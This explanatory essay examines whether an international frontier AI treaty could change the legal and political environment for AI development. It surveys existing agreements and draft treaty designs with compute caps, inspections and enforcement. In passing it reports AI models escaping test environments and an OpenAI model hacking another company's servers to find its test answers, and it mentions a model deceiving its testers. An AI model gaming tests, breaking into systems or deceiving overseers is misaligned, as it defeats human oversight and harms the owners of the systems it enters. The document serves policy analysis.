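# Could a Frontier AI Treaty Change the Legal and Political Environment for AI Development?

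## What is a frontier AI treaty supposed to change?

A frontier AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states about the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their development. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists and no governments are negotiating one. The idea still has supporters among campaigners, former heads of state, arms-control officials and international lawyers. Some of them argue that states should conclude the treaty before anyone knows how to keep very capable AI systems under human control.

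Which models count as "frontier" changes as the technology advances. A leading model from 2023 would be unremarkable now, so a treaty cannot simply name the systems it governs. Several proposals instead use a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Many also address artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built ASI, though some companies are openly trying. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing the firm as above all "a superintelligence research company".

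### How an agreement comes to bind a state

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a pact, a protocol or an exchange of letters can be a binding treaty, whatever its title, if the states behind it meant to take on obligations under international law. A summit declaration that repeatedly uses the word "commit" usually isn't a treaty, because the governments that endorse it intend a political promise. Breaking that promise may embarrass a government, but it gives other states no legal claim.

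Consent normally comes in stages. Negotiators agree a text and governments sign it. Where a treaty needs ratification, signing obliges a state only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the formal act of consent, and it usually follows approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour, though presidents also conclude many international agreements by other routes. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty enters into force only when a condition set in its text is met, often a number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by a list of named states. A state that has consented to a treaty in force is a party, and every other state is a non-party, even if it signed.

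Those stages can be decades apart. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. The United States and China signed it that year but have never ratified it, so it is still not in force thirty years later.

States can also define their commitments in stages. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine the framework convention, a treaty that begins with loosely specified duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. A government can join such a treaty without committing to much, so its joining may mean little until states agree on protocols.

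Which states join a frontier AI treaty matters more than how many. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and the developers closest behind them are Chinese. A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development, which is why they count as the major parties. A few other places matter because of what they supply. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them.

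### Who wants a treaty, and of what kind

The latest calls followed a bad fortnight for the industry. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that models had broken out of test environments. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) describes one case in which an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company's servers while looking for the answers to its test. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and Altman quickly made the same promise. Two days later, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter reported in *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*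 (Global Issues, 2026).

Three appeals to governments and lawyers appeared within the next ten days. The first was *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), in which Harold Koh, a former chief lawyer of the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue that the companies' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that states have governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, followed on 23 September with *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which urges governments to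 act without waiting for "another warning shot".

These people agree that governments should step in but differ on what governments should do. Miotti wants the United States to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build an agreement on the model of "trust but verify". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also argues for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, but would have Britain go first and gather a coalition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a ban that would last only until developers have adequate means of reducing the risk.

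Others want oversight that lets frontier development continue on certain conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes such a treaty. According to its announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. An intermediate plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July, calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries moving towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

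Robinson and Üzümcü seem closer to the oversight camp, judging by the other causes they support. Both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on specific prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign gives possible examples, such as a ban on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but it endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Robinson also belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders. The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence* calls for legal frameworks and a global body to set norms, and describes the governance crisis as a failure of political leadership, "not a technical challenge".

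### Four claims

Apart from the dispute over bans, the case for a treaty consists of four claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

A treaty would create a public norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, and a state that breached it would face criticism or need an excuse. At present, a government whose companies train a dangerous system has broken no agreed rule, and critics can say only that it was unwise. But norms can also be developed without a treaty. Koh helped to found the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers that published statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 experts. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* quotes Koh as saying he started it because other groups working on the norms "were all stalemated". If lawyers can set out a standard by themselves,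 the case for a treaty depends on what the consent of states would add.

A treaty also creates bodies that keep meeting after it is signed. They can inspect, collect reports, interpret vague clauses and revise outdated rules. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, treats these bodies as central. It compares the present moment with the one that produced the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and proposes a treaty-based organisation, building on an initiative that China put forward in July 2025, to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

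The third claim is that a treaty would change incentives inside the member states. A company that slows down alone risks losing the market to one that doesn't, which limits what promises like Amodei's can achieve. Under a common rule, a cautious company knows that its rivals face the same restraint. Tang reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself, which suggests they wanted something like a common rule. A parliament that must carry out a treaty also debates how to regulate AI rather than whether to, and an investor who expects a ban on superintelligence will pay less for a company that plans to build it. These effects are plausible, but they depend on people in business and politics believing that the treaty will last.

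Finally, supporters expect the treaty to change the conduct of states that never join. Miotti's version relies on pressure from members, who would respond to an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. The narrow chip supply chain makes those threats more credible. Browne relies more on common interest, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Both mechanisms seem more likely to sway a small country than a major power. A coalition that included the United States could make chips hard to get for most of the world, but if the United States refused to join, members would be trying to coerce the country whose companies design those chips.

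### Why the safety problem can stay open

None of the four claims depends on a method for making advanced AI safe. Governments can declare that nobody may build superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe. A standing body is most useful when the rules are unsettled. Companies respond to licences, audits and penalties, and export controls work on chips, whether or not anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

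In *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a 2026 essay, David Manheim argues that states with a clear and largely shared aim can negotiate, and even sign, a treaty while many technical details remain open, because treaties often contain procedures for updating their rules. His main example is nuclear weapons. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted no nuclear war but disagreed about how to prevent one, and they wrote a series of treaties on tests, proliferation and arsenals. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons left the specifics of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. An AI treaty could treat its numerical thresholds the same way.

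Manheim overstates the record in places. The essay says the nuclear powers have generally embraced a policy of no first use, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France have no such policy. The narrower point about sequence is still sound.

Miotti and Browne go further and treat ignorance as the reason to act, arguing that prohibition is the only safe course because no technical solution is in sight. This depends more on politics than on science, since governments must first agree that the danger is real and grave enough to justify giving up a possible advantage. Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". Manheim's own counter-example is a treaty negotiated without an agreed aim. In 2021 the members of the World Health Organization agreed that they needed a binding pandemic treaty, but they never agreed on its purpose, and by Manheim's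 account the result contains no real commitments.

A treaty still depends on technical knowledge, because the parties need something they can count to verify each other's compliance. Miotti proposes counting chips and data centres. Data centres draw as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Counting may be enough to enforce a ban, but oversight requires more, because an inspector with the power to halt an unacceptably risky project has to be able to recognise one. Supporters of oversight therefore need more from safety science than supporters of a ban do, even though they ask less of governments politically.

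*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) questions whether states could or should build institutions to regulate something as ubiquitous as AI. It favours narrow regimes for discrete problems, such as autonomous weapons, where agreement is easier to reach. This objection applies less to a treaty confined to frontier development, which would leave most uses of AI alone. But agreement would still be difficult, because the frontier is where the major parties see the most to gain.

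### Four levels of change

If governments concluded a treaty, people would disagree about whether it had worked, partly because a change could appear at any of four levels and they would be looking at different ones.

| Level | What would count as a change | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What governments say | Officials treat some AI development as off limits, and deny or excuse breaches | Speeches, votes, signatures |
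| What their laws require | Developers face new duties to report, obtain a licence or stop | Statutes, regulators' powers and budgets |
| What developers do | Companies delay or cancel training runs, or admit inspectors | Computing use, audit reports, spending |
| Whether danger falls | A catastrophe becomes less likely | No direct measure; incidents and safety tests offer hints |

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. A government can condemn reckless AI development for years without passing a law, or sign a treaty and never ratify it. Even a law that passes can fail if the regulator lacks the staff to inspect anything or a company moves its training abroad.

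A compute threshold can also become less effective at limiting capabilities over time, even if every company complies. Suppose a treaty caps training at a fixed amount of computation, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a developer at the cap could build a system that would have required eight times as much computation when the treaty began. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware to make monitoring harder within years, which is a large part of the case for moving quickly.

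A treaty could change developers' conduct without reducing danger. They might stop the large training runs it forbids and put the effort into work it does not cover, or the riskiest work might move to a country that has not joined.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, when developers behave well for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Amodei and Altman promised to admit permanent outside evaluators when no treaty existed. If a treaty requiring such evaluators had entered into force the following month, a careless observer would have credited it with conduct that two of the leading companies had already pledged. This is the selection effect, the error of crediting a treaty with good conduct that its members would have shown without it. Avoiding it requires estimating what parties would have done without the treaty, usually by comparing them with similar non-parties or with their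 own earlier behaviour.

The fourth level matters most and is the hardest to observe. Tang reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. If a treaty halved that risk, no one could measure the difference. The nuclear case shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. In defence of an AI treaty, Miotti observes that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but the first treaty limiting nuclear tests dates from 1963 and the non-proliferation treaty from 1968. Roughly the first two decades of that record therefore came before the treaties that are supposed to explain it. Browne attributes the entire record to "a combination of statecraft, luck, and occasionally the narrowest of margins".

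## How much have governments agreed on AI already?

By December 2026, governments had agreed on a human rights convention on AI, a new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, a scientific panel at the UN, a dialogue between the United States and China, and a plan to spend two more years on a text about autonomous weapons. None of these limits the training of frontier models. Some could still change what governments do, and any estimate of what a frontier AI treaty would add should exclude those changes.

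### A convention that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) would require governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to protect privacy and equality, and give people a way to complain when an AI system significantly affects their rights. Each would also need an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and would have to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already meet these duties would not have to change them.

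The convention is looser on companies than on governments. It applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For other private activity, each state declares whether it will address the risks by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may amend its choice at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the chapters, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act, which it passed before signing the convention. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

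The convention takes effect roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. So far only the EU has done so, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the convention's first party, which is premature while the convention is not in force. Claims online that the convention took effect in November 2025 are wrong. If enough signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

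The convention has 21 signatories. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China took no part in the drafting, so it could not sign. It can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

Even in force, the convention would place no specific duty on frontier models. Its definition of an AI system covers both a program that flags suspicious benefit claims and the most capable model in the world, with no compute threshold to separate them. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". That exclusion covers training a frontier model and much of the testing before release, which is where people who fear a loss of control most want rules. National defence is outside the convention, and states need not apply it to national security work either. Opinio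 Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong because such work is still expected to respect international law.

The research exclusion does not cover testing that could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that the test in which an OpenAI model hacked into another company's servers falls under this exception. The parties must also exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that have "arisen in research contexts". A government could therefore use the convention to ask another party about a laboratory accident. It could not do much if that party refused to answer, because the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that both sides choose.

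States could also build on the convention, whose preamble anticipates "further instruments" on specific issues. A protocol on frontier AI is conceivable, but it would start without China. Amending the convention itself would be slow, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

### The UN panel and the Shanghai organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts write an annual report on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and excluded military AI from the panel's work. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and outside groups, with its first two meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its meetings produce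 summaries of discussion, which later negotiators may use or ignore.

On 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). It was responding to the OpenAI incident, whose victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The warning is not binding, but scientific reports can help bring about a treaty. The UN's climate panel, for example, published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments adopted the climate convention.

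China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the 29 founders, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University (2026) records that seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance.

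An agreement of this sort can be fully binding without restricting what its members do with AI, if it commits them only to a headquarters, a membership and a series of meetings. It would affect frontier development only if the members later let the organisation set standards and then followed them. The United States has not signed it. The United States and the other major party have therefore signed different AI treaties, though Georgia has signed both.

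### A week in New York

The panel issued its warning on the Monday of a busy week at the General Assembly. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that AI must remain under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology, and Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump told the same audience that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Aguirre reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

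The declaration is a political commitment, and its central phrase, "human control", is vague enough that governments that accept it may want very different things. It could mean that someone can switch a system off, that someone approves each consequential action, or only that a company's board takes responsibility.

The Security Council is more powerful than the General Assembly because it can impose binding obligations on every UN member. But the company leaders only briefed the Council and gave it no proposal to vote on, and the United States could veto any resolution that followed.

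The United States objects to international authority over AI as such. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control", and that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. These positions are hard to reconcile with a treaty that has an international inspectorate. A direct bargain with Beijing might be easier, since the administration was arranging one that same week.

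Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, welcomed the speeches but wanted something more practical. He called on "every country" to require licences before development and before release, hold companies and their executives liable, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and exclude unsafe companies from its market. A government could do all of this without a treaty, although a halt in one country would do little if developers elsewhere carried on.

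### Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping visited the White House in the same week. On 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular US-China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for SI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general, not specifically ASI, because the two governments agreed to say "super intelligence" where others say "artificial intelligence".

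The White House did not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan notes that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts might cover a cyberattack by a runaway model but not a model that deceived its testers and was caught in time. For anyone worried about loss of control, a warning about the deception could be as valuable as one about the cyberattack.

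The public record of the channel is less formal and less detailed than that of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared it. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963 in a signed memorandum with a public annex that specified even the route of the telegraph cable, while the White House published only a summary for the AI channel.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. He said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would also let each side alert the other to serious incidents. Exchanging testing methods could help a future treaty, because inspectors from two countries would struggle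 to agree on whether a model is dangerous if their governments measure danger differently. But Bessent was describing what he expected the governments to discuss, and neither has promised to test a model or to hold one back if it fails.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders gathered on 18 and 19 November. Treasury Secretary Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Bessent described the new agreement's scope in three different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". A drone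 that picks its own target during a battle would breach the first version but might be allowed under the other two. The article mentions no written text that would settle the scope and gives no Chinese account of what Xi accepted.

The two countries kept competing throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that American developers had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

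### The word "negotiate"

That same week, diplomats in Geneva were trying to start negotiations on a binding rule about military AI. They were meeting at the five-yearly review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The treaty's members have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

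Most governments taking part wanted a sixth protocol. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, and that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient and blocked the agenda on the first day.

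*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the last night. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but readers can easily follow the changes in wording whatever their own views.

| When | What the proposal would have had states do |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain |
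| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. It objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other delegations gave up both. The conference instead gave a group of government experts a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the drafting is finished.

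The consensus rule explains most of this. A decision passes only if no state objects, so the majority had to offer Russia weaker text or accept no agreement. Russia gave up nothing in return for each concession, so it had every reason to wait for the next one. The United States could let Russia take most of the blame for a result that suited both countries. The rule will apply again when the experts finish, so Løvold concludes that either Russia or the United States can still veto a binding protocol.

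The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is partly right, because the group may now draft an instrument, whereas its previous mandate, from 2023, asked it only to formulate elements of one. But Løvold is probably right that states wanting binding rules soon will have to look elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did when they left this forum in the 1990s.

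The Geneva talks are a useful guide to the American position, though they concerned weapons and a frontier AI treaty would cover a different subject, perhaps in a different forum. On 19 November, by Bessent's account, Trump agreed with Xi that humans must be involved in major military actions. Two nights later, American diplomats were helping to prevent binding rules on autonomous weapons from being considered. The administration seems willing to state a norm but not to let an international body turn it into law.

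### What has changed without a frontier treaty

Officials' language has changed the most. In autumn 2026, governments on several continents publicly agreed that humans should stay in control of AI, and by Bessent's account the leaders of both major parties accepted a military version of the idea. A frontier treaty that opened with this principle would repeat what many governments have already said, but it would also define the principle and make it binding.

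The effect on law is much smaller. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it committed to applying a law that companies already had to follow. The convention has had more effect in Switzerland, where the government decided in 2025 to ratify it and to prepare the changes in Swiss law that this requires. It is therefore shaping Swiss legislation before it has entered into force. But none of the leading frontier developers is based in Switzerland. The rules that do apply to those developers, such as the EU's AI Act and some American state laws, came from legislatures that acted without a treaty.

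Effects on what developers do are harder to find. Amodei and Altman promised to admit permanent outside evaluators, but they did so more than a week before the UN declaration and the US-China announcement, so neither event can explain the promise. The incident channel might eventually influence developers' conduct, since a government that has to warn a rival about an accident needs its own companies to report accidents promptly. The channel could have this effect without a treaty. If the United States and China later signed a treaty requiring them to report incidents, a fair test of its effect would compare the warnings sent under it with those sent through the channel before it. That comparison would be possible only if both governments disclosed how often they had used the channel.

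## How could a treaty govern AI before its safety questions are settled?

A treaty that leaves technical details open must specify who will decide them later and whether those decisions bind governments that disagree with them. Drafters can do this in several ways.

| Device | Who decides | Is a dissenting party bound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework agreement with later protocols | Each state, one protocol at a time | No, it can decline to ratify |
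| Technical annex | Usually the parties, by a set majority | Yes, unless the treaty lets it opt out |
| Scientific body | The experts on it | No, its findings are advice |
| Regular conference of the parties | The parties, often by consensus | Under consensus it can block the decision |
| Inspections | A council or inspectorate | Yes, it consented in advance |
| Review date | The parties together | The old rules continue, unless the treaty is due to expire |
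| Exit clause | The departing state alone | Only until its notice runs out |

Protocols are the least coercive of these devices, because a state can join a convention without ratifying its protocols. The United States is a party to the UN climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so Kyoto's emission targets never bound it. If the compute limits for AI were in a protocol, the country with the most computing power could likewise join the convention and ignore the protocol. *International Agreements on AI Safety* records that Villalobos and Maas, who favour a framework convention for AI, advise listing the protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them. A timetable puts pressure on negotiators, but states can still decline to ratify the protocols.

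Annexes are faster to update because the parties can change a number or a list without ratifying anything. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, two-thirds of the parties voting can add a species to the protected list, but a country can opt out for that species by objecting within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such opt-out, so an approved technical change to its annexes binds every party. Parties to the ozone treaty can likewise tighten existing limits over a member's objection. An opt-out would do more damage in an AI treaty than in a wildlife treaty, because the state most likely to use it is the one with the most advanced developers.

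How easily a conference of the parties can make decisions depends on its voting rule. The climate convention's members have never agreed on one, so they work by consensus, and a few objectors can hold up a decision. Inspections can be harder to block. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection", which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

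### A cap on training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early proposal for a treaty of this kind. It would ban systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training, and regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would work out most of the implementation later, meeting in Geneva every year to review the cap and negotiating "in good faith" to create an agency to enforce it. Any two ratifications would bring the treaty into force, so it could take effect without the United States or China.

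*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft so far, keeps the same cap and adds mechanisms for implementing it. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it in 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

Article I forbids the parties to develop ASI or let anyone in their territory do so. Because nobody knows how close to ASI developers can safely get, it also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Article II defines ASI as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. The draft therefore creates a legal presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI, so an inspector only has to measure computation.

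Under Article IV, training runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse. The article forbids runs above 10²⁴, with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the limit on further training is 10²³.

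These numbers are deliberately low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The cap is less than a tenth of that amount of compute, so companies could keep running their current models but could not train new ones on a comparable scale. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

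Article III gives the main decisions to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which must both agree. A technical body under the Council proposes changes to the thresholds and definitions. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The other parties have little say over amendments, which take effect for everyone once the Council agrees. India or France could therefore be bound by an amendment on which it had no vote. Either could leave, but only after a year's notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that this goes beyond what they could find in earlier treaties.

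*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, distributes power differently. Its 15-member council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions need only a majority. The United States could therefore be outvoted on a threshold and still be bound by the result. Most governments would probably find this fairer, but the United States and China would find it much harder to sign.

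### Chips, research and force

Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft make the training limits enforceable by controlling hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow. The parties would also track new chips from the factory onwards. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, its operator would have to switch them off.

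Finding the existing chips is the hard part. Article V gives the parties 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, but the draft's plan allows up to two years for the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Articles VIII and IX restrict research because better algorithms would weaken the cap. A division of the technical body would classify sensitive research as either controlled, and open to review, or banned, so that no party could fund, teach or publish it. Inspectors would interview researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work.

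Countries outside the treaty normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored computing power from members. The draft restricts outsiders because a halt confined to the United States and China might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

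Under Article XI, a party accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then order more monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council acts only by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The same rule governs challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft requires unanimous approval for an inspection, whereas under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Resident inspectors would still watch the declared data centres, and both countries would still spy on each other. The veto matters most for undeclared sites, which challenge inspections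 are meant to reach.

Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that someone is building ASI can use force without such approval. These "Protective Actions" range from sabotaging computers to bombing a data centre, and can target members or non-members. They must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, come after milder measures such as sanctions. Other parties promise not to treat them as provocations, and the Council reviews them afterwards. It is worrying that one government can easily block an inspection while another can justify an attack comparatively easily. The majority voting in the sister text would be safer here, because its council could send inspectors to a site in China or the United States over that country's objection.

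### The price, and who would pay it

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and expose secrets to foreign inspectors. They also acknowledge that it would give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computing, which an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to ASI is more dangerous, including for political freedom, since a handful of people might control the most powerful technology ever built.

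They also concede that the political will is missing, and the abstract published in July 2026 repeats this. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly. That is possible, but a government that signs out of fear may not stay afraid for the decades that the authors think a halt might need.

The draft comes with a staged plan for adoption. The United States and China would begin by jointly renouncing some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on power grids. They would then open secure channels between officials, disclose their most consequential systems to each other in confidence, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September fits the second stage. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,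 2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Neither government has announced that it will disclose its systems or give notice of training runs, the steps that would begin to test whether verification works.

### Audits in place of a ban

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable. Public AI safety institutes would test the models during development, with access to their inner workings, while accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management.

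The treaty does not set a number for its threshold and would leave that choice to the institutes. Earlier proposals would start regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

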